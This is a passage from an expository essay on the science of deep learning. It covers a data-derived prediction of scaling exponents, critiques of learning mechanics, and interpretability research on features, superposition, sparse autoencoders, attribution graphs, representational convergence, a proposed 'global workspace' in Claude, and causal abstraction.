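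The theory uses two measurements of the text. The first is how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader takes more of the preceding tokens into account. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which is proportional to n^(−β). (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla equation.)

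In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A network can therefore use a clue at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the longest useful context is

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the network makes good use of everything within that distance, the remaining excess loss is the uncertainty at n*:

L − L∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and context.

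Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TinyStories** | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| **WikiText** | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the useful context about 3.7 times as long and reduce the excess loss by 35 per cent. On WikiText, it should reduce the excess loss by 28 per cent.

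They then trained networks similar to GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA on samples of different sizes. The loss fell at about the predicted rates on both collections. They also plotted a learning curve for each context length. The theory implies that these curves have the same shape and differ only in scale. After rescaling by the measured γ and β, they fell roughly onto a single curve. This is a more demanding test than matching one exponent, because dozens of curves could have failed to line up.

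The constants here come close to the standard of Herbert Simon's equation for short-term memory. Cagnetta and colleagues obtained β by counting tokens in the text. But there are too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so they took it from the losses of trained networks. The prediction therefore partly depends on the kind of system it describes. They partly address this by showing consistent results from networks of quite different designs and from a method that looks up matching passages instead of training a network.

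In WikiText, correlations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues used only the rate for shorter distances because their networks could not use correlations at longer ones. For the LLaMA-style networks on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the measured 0.88, although the overall exponent still agreed with the prediction. They do not explain this mismatch. The theory also gives only the steepness of the curve, which is not enough to calculate a model's loss, and it does not cover the exponent for model size.

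The most important limit is scale. The networks in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, about a sentence or two, while commercial models accept more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. If the TinyStories formula held at that scale, extending the useful context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data, but the change of rate in WikiText is a reason to doubt that the formula holds that far.

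The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this held for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect it to fail for shallow networks but hope it holds for a broad class of deep ones, which would then share the same exponents. This is again a qualitative claim about a class of systems, and the equation applies only to that class. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, networks designed for images can learn faster than the theory allows, so the exponent may depend on the network as well as the text.

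Simon and colleagues mention this result as recent progress but say that no framework can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings. That still seems right. Results on two small collections of text are a good start, and the obvious next step is to measure γ and β on ordinary web text and publish the predicted exponent before training the networks.

### Objections to the programme

Simon and colleagues concede that most large-scale statistics of a network do not follow any simple general law, or at least do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The qualification is reasonable, since the faults of the Atlantic floor also seemed to follow no law until Morgan drew them around the right pole. But it also makes the programme hard to refute, because a theorist who finds no law can always keep looking for a better quantity. Simon and colleagues also expect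 that building up to a theory of language models will be difficult and slow, and that in the meantime theorists will explain small parts of the system.

Some critics argue that a theory of deep learning would have appeared by now if one were possible. Proponents reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that it now attracts people from many fields, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is a fair answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it gives no positive reason to expect one.

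*Quick paper review*, a response on LessWrong, finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case that it will be useful or broad. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena people already knew about and has produced little of practical value. The main exception is the rules for scaling settings such as the learning rate, but the reviewer says people could have found these by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers had told the reviewer that such academic theories do not help them with language models.

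The short calculation with n activations supports the point about toy models, since it gives the right direction of the effect in a few lines. However, it does not give the right exponent for every layer or show that only two kinds of limit exist. Simon and colleagues also list practical successes that the review gives less weight, including new training methods and ways of tracing a model's output to particular training examples. Their list is less impressive than it looks. It includes the scaling laws, which are useful but came from experiment, and it contains few results that somebody derived before practitioners had them.

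A reader of the review replied that if sophisticated theories of the learning process explain so little about the most advanced models, the explanation is probably in the data. The reviewer was not persuaded, because theory in 2016 was also sophisticated and had even less to do with practice, so sophistication is a poor guide to whether a theory addresses the right thing. The reviewer added that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, generalisation must depend on the learner as well as on the structure of the data, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. Simon and colleagues also say that both kinds of theory are necessary. The result of Cagnetta and colleagues illustrates this, because its numbers come from the text but the formula that combines them depends on how deep networks learn.

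The reviewer also asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. Marr had raised the same doubt about AI. Learning mechanics does not remove that doubt about explaining what a network has learned, because its laws describe quantities such as the loss, the sharpness and the best learning rate.

Simon and colleagues want their theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work, where the limits of an average-case theory matter most. They also suggest that regulators will need a clear account of what they are regulating. An average-case theory can be accurate and still miss a dangerous behaviour that appears on one input in a million, because something so rare hardly changes the average. The reviewer makes the related objection that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so an auditor could not use it to check that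 network. Simon and colleagues largely agree, since they leave questions about meaning to mechanistic interpretability and hope to make its assumptions more rigorous.

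## Qualitative claims about the inside of neural networks

Finding out what a particular network has learned requires looking inside it, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do. Simon and colleagues want mechanistic interpretability to be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics to be its physics. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had earlier proposed a "cellular biology of deep learning" and modelled its main claims on an early version of cell theory.

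### Three claims modelled on Schwann's

In 1839 the German physiologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. He held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block of the organism. Biologists still accept both claims. He also held that cells form much as crystals do, which is wrong, because new cells come from the division of old ones. Olah and colleagues thought it was worth stating a strong claim clearly even if it might turn out to be as wrong as that one. Their claims were:

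1. Features: the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, and people can understand them.
2. Circuits: the network's parameters connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
3. Universality: similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

A direction in a layer specifies a weighted sum of its units' activations. In a layer with two units, the direction (1, 0) gives the first unit's activation alone, while (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. All three claims are laws of qualitative structure in Newell and Simon's sense.

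Most of the evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that Google built to classify photographs. It has a family of units that respond to curves, each at a different angle. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image, one unit gradually stopped responding and the next one started. They also found that the positive parameters connecting these units to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer were arranged in a curve. They then set the parameters by hand according to this explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. This meets Lillicrap and Kording's standard for understanding, though only for a tiny part of one network.

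The claim about circuits is the easiest to refute in a particular case. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its parameters, and that prediction can be wrong. The universality claim would be false if networks trained on similar data had quite different features. The claim about features is harder to test, because a researcher who can't make sense of a direction can study it for longer or try a different one, and nobody has said when to give up. Olah and colleagues also meant the claims partly as advice on how to study networks, which can be useful even if the claims are false.

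Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". Curve detectors had turned up in four well-known image networks, and a few other simple features had recurred. They thought circuits research could survive if universality were false, but it would have to change. If every species had completely different organelles, biologists would probably study a few important species instead of cells in general. Interpretability researchers, they wrote, would likewise have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

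### Three features in two dimensions

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such units are a serious problem for interpreting the network, because a connection between two units with five meanings each leaves 25 possible connections to disentangle. Olah and colleagues found a clue to how such units arise in another part of the network, where one unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car detector, and the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves units for more important tasks.

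A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). The three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the reading is perfect. When more than one feature is present, they can distort each other's readings, which researchers call interference. With the first two features, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the next layer gets the right features at half their strength. With all three, the activations cancel out and every reading is 0.

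How much damage it does depends on how often features occur together. If each is present with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are present is

3p² (1 − p) + p³

which is also the formula for the failure of von Neumann's majority vote. With p = 0.01, interference occurs on about 0.03 per cent of inputs. A layer that gave one unit to each of two features and ignored the third would go wrong whenever the third was present, on 1 per cent of inputs. Superposition is therefore much the better choice when features are rare. At p = 0.5 the two designs make errors equally often, and above that superposition is worse.

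In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the features were rare, the networks stored all five in superposition, arranged as a pentagon. This work put a qualitative claim about superposition in quantitative form and specified a condition under which superposition should disappear. The vaguer claim that networks mix their features could not have been proved wrong in this way. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so the evidence for superposition there is good but less direct.

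A layer with m units has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m.

### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and most of them are absent most of the time, a second network can search for them. This network is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations x of one layer, computes a strength fᵢ for each of a large number of candidate features, and tries to rebuild the activations from them:

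x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

No strength can be negative, and every direction dᵢ has length 1. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths so as to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term measures the error in rebuilding. The second is a penalty that favours explanations with few active features, and λ sets its weight.

The three features in two dimensions show why the penalty is necessary. When only the second feature is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), which is 1 × d₂. But the three directions add up to zero, so the same activations are also 0.2 × d₁ + 1.2 × d₂ + 0.2 × d₃. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 1.6 in the second, so the penalty favours the first version, which is the correct one.

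Once the autoencoder is trained, researchers read the passages on which each feature is active and label it. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched for up to 34 million features in one layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers. They found features for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. The rarer a concept was in the text, the less likely it was to have a feature. A concept had about an even chance of having one if it appeared roughly once in every N tokens, where N is the number of working features in the autoencoder. If this holds more widely, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about a billion features. Researchers can use this rule to estimate how much a search will miss, which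 they could not do from labels alone.

The penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose a network has one feature for red and another for triangles, with directions at right angles, and the data contain only red triangles. Two separate features of strength 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single feature for red triangles gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, and rebuilds the activations equally well. Training will therefore favour the single feature even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

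It is doubtful that autoencoders find the network's own units. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs, which suggests that the features depend partly on the autoencoder. The network may still have definite features, because there may be so many that each run finds a different selection. But Patrick Leask and colleagues found in the same year that features can be divided further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so there may be no correct level at which to stop.

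Thomas Heap and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2025 by training autoencoders on language models with random parameters. The resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models on an automatic test of how well a short description fits a feature. A random network still passes on some information about its input, so a feature can have a sensible label even if the network has learned nothing. Changing a feature and predicting the effect, as Templeton and colleagues did with the bridge, is better evidence than a sensible label.

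Some features need more than one direction to represent them. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up two dimensions. A circle suits the days because it puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. When the researchers moved the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B around the circle, the models changed their answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

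Researchers have therefore narrowed the claim about features. They can confirm what many directions mean by changing them, but some features have other shapes, and no one has shown that a network has a unique set of features. Researchers still call all of these "features", much as people can keep the cell doctrine by deciding what counts as alive.

### A graph of one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace whole computations in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features across all the layers, to imitate the model's neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing the active features and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. They removed the minor contributions and grouped similar features by hand.

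When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed that it both worked out that the state is Texas and used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", but there were also direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results.

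In another case, the model wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the line began. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

These experiments are good evidence that particular circuits exist, but much weaker evidence for the general claim. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published cases come from those successes. "Satisfying" is a judgement, so another group could get a different share from the same graphs. Even the successes explain only a small fraction of what happens in the model. For example, the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model drew on one earlier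 word rather than another. Each graph also includes nodes that nobody can interpret, which represent the part of the activations that the 30 million features fail to reproduce.

The other three-quarters of the answers may come from circuits that a better tool would reveal, or from so many small contributions that no short account exists. Marr pointed out that we cannot tell which from a failed search. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was how complex the mechanisms are, even for simple prompts. They also warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

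### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Universality is false if taken literally. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 equals 2, and found that the networks learned at least two different algorithms, depending on their design. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting values and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons had close counterparts in the other copies. Superposition could explain some of these differences, because two networks might have the same features but spread them over their neurons differently.

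Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one has seen only images and another only text.

The simplest test of how alike two models are uses pictures with captions. A vision model turns each picture into a vector, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each picture, the researcher lists the ten other pictures with the nearest vectors, does the same for its caption, and counts how many picture-caption pairs appear on both lists. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent (10/1,023) of their neighbours. Other measures, which use the distances or similarities between all the vectors, had also suggested that larger models are more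 alike.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that much of this evidence was an artefact of model size. Measures based on distances or similarities tend to give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors, and larger models have vectors with more dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a good match by luck.

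Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that any real relationship disappears, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If s is the real score and τ is a score that the shuffled data seldom exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.5 looks impressive, but if shuffled data often reach 0.4, it shrinks to 0.17.

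Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a common measure called linear CKA, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the representations in different networks are converging on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

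*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore distances, whereas measures like CKA are global and depend on distances or similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that also ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the examples in each model, then counts the links that two models share. This score also rose with the models' ability after correction, so the agreement is not only local.

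When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. But their requirement was severe. A shared link whose lengths in the two models are a and b counts for

exp(−|ln(a/b)|/τ)

where τ is now a tolerance. At the setting they call moderate, τ is 0.01, and a difference of 1 per cent already reduces the link's weight to 0.37. It would be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed so closely. The result would mean more if the trend also flattened with a tolerance of 10 or 20 per cent.

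According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the original hypothesis in its idealised form implies that distances agree, but its main measure only checks which items are neighbours, so the evidence for it had never tested the whole claim. The paper also gives an example of how coarse the agreement can be. In an attempt to match pictures with captions without any known pairs, the right partner ranked on average behind 15 per cent of the candidates, compared with 0.06 per cent for CLIP, a model trained on such pairs.

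Universality has thus been narrowed to a claim that more capable networks are more similar in which things they represent as alike. Researchers needed measurements to reject part of the original claim, because "networks converge" is too vague to refute on its own. But measurements alone could not settle the matter, because every measure depends on a decision about what counts as similar. None of these results shows that networks share circuits, since different circuits could produce the same pattern of similarities.

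### The claim of a global workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that Claude models have developed something that works like the shared workspace described by global workspace theory. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can use it, and this is the information that people can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts posture, which the brain adjusts without our noticing, with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping.

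Their method starts with the activations h in one of the model's layers. They calculate how a small change in h would alter the final layer, at that point in the text and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

J, combined with the step that turns the final layer into words, gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some point. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

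In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. The directions for "nine" and then "seven" became active in successive layers, although neither word was in the sentence. The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations, so most of the model's processing lies outside it.

To test whether this small part is special, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped its choice for another. The new concept was among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped only the inside part, and in 5 per cent when they swapped only the outside part with the same strength, even though the outside part contained about 93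 per cent of each vector's variance.

This result is less surprising because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the model's output, and they acknowledge that some connection with its reports was to be expected. Their experiments on reasoning are more informative. When they replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello in the passage's language, but it continued to write in Spanish. The theory predicts this division between deliberate and automatic processing.

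They also used the claim to invent a training method, which is the kind of discovery a good law of qualitative structure should lead to. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when someone interrupts it should change how it behaves without an interruption. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved in uninterrupted use. When they removed the new concepts from the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared.

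Anthropic invited outside researchers to reply, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped to develop the theory for the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues found the work important but disagreed about how far the comparison goes. Dehaene and Naccache saw many parallels but pointed out that information enters the human workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which has not yet been fully demonstrated in Claude. The brain also keeps the information active through loops between regions, which are largely absent from the model. And 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind, although later analyses suggested that the 25 amount to about six ideas.

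Patrick Butlin and three other researchers, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, called the case for a workspace "not conclusive". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was persuaded that models have a space for intermediate results, and he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He took no strong position on whether this space resembles a global workspace. He also expects the method to miss concepts that have no token of their own, such as twenty-two in a model that reads each digit separately.

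The claim that some language models keep intermediate results in a small, widely used part of their activations has good support for a recent claim, though the name "global workspace" is disputed. The numbers make the claim more precise, but it is not a quantitative law, because no equation relates the size of the J-space to anything a researcher can set, and the limit of 25 is partly a choice.

### Whether the claims should become formal

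Olah and colleagues noticed that people in their field worried that their work was too qualitative to count as science. They replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think qualitative investigations are the best test of an interpretability method, just as discoveries are the best test of a microscope. Simon and colleagues expect such qualitative work and their own mathematical theory to help each other.

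The best argument against replacing these claims with equations is that equations do not specify what a feature means. A theorist can calculate how many directions fit into a layer and how much they interfere, but the calculation does not show which of them, if any, represents Texas. Finding that out requires examining how a direction responds to text about Texas and how changing the direction affects the model's behaviour. Biologists likewise needed experiments to find out what each codon stands for. But arithmetic helped to show that codons have three bases, so a science of meanings can still have formal parts.

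In 2024 the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook proposed a different standard for interpretability research, taken from the life sciences. They argued that AI researchers should look for the functional organisation of a whole trained system, with the strategies biologists use to discover mechanisms. The Dallas graph fits this idea well because it shows labelled parts, what they do and in what order, and has acknowledged gaps, like the mechanism sketches of molecular biology. Under this standard, researchers must show what a part contributes as well as label it. The comparison with biology is weaker for the boundaries of features, because these depend partly on the autoencoder, while a ribosome's boundary is the same whichever microscope a biologist uses.

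Other researchers want formal definitions because the usual tests can accept too many explanations. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that, in very small networks trained on simple logical functions, many different circuits explained the same behaviour equally well by the usual criteria. Researchers can't tell which circuit is the right one without a stricter definition.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed the best-known proposal, causal abstraction. It treats an explanation as a small algorithm and requires each of its variables to correspond to some part of the network. Changing the variable must have the same effect as changing the part. An algorithm for the Dallas question might have a variable for the state. Setting it to California makes the algorithm output "Sacramento", and the corresponding change inside the network must make the network output "Sacramento" too.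 A researcher can repeat this for many pairs of prompts and report how often the algorithm and the network agree.

However, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that almost any network matches any algorithm under this definition if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated. On a task like the one about Mary, John and the drink, they found a perfect match even for language models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. The definition needs to restrict how a network can represent a variable. The obvious restriction is that each variable must correspond to a direction, which is close to the first claim Olah and colleagues made in 2020. So the formal definition depends on a qualitative claim about what networks consist of, and researchers need experiments to get that claim right. If they allow only single directions, for example, they will miss the circle that represents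 the weekdays in Mistral 7B.
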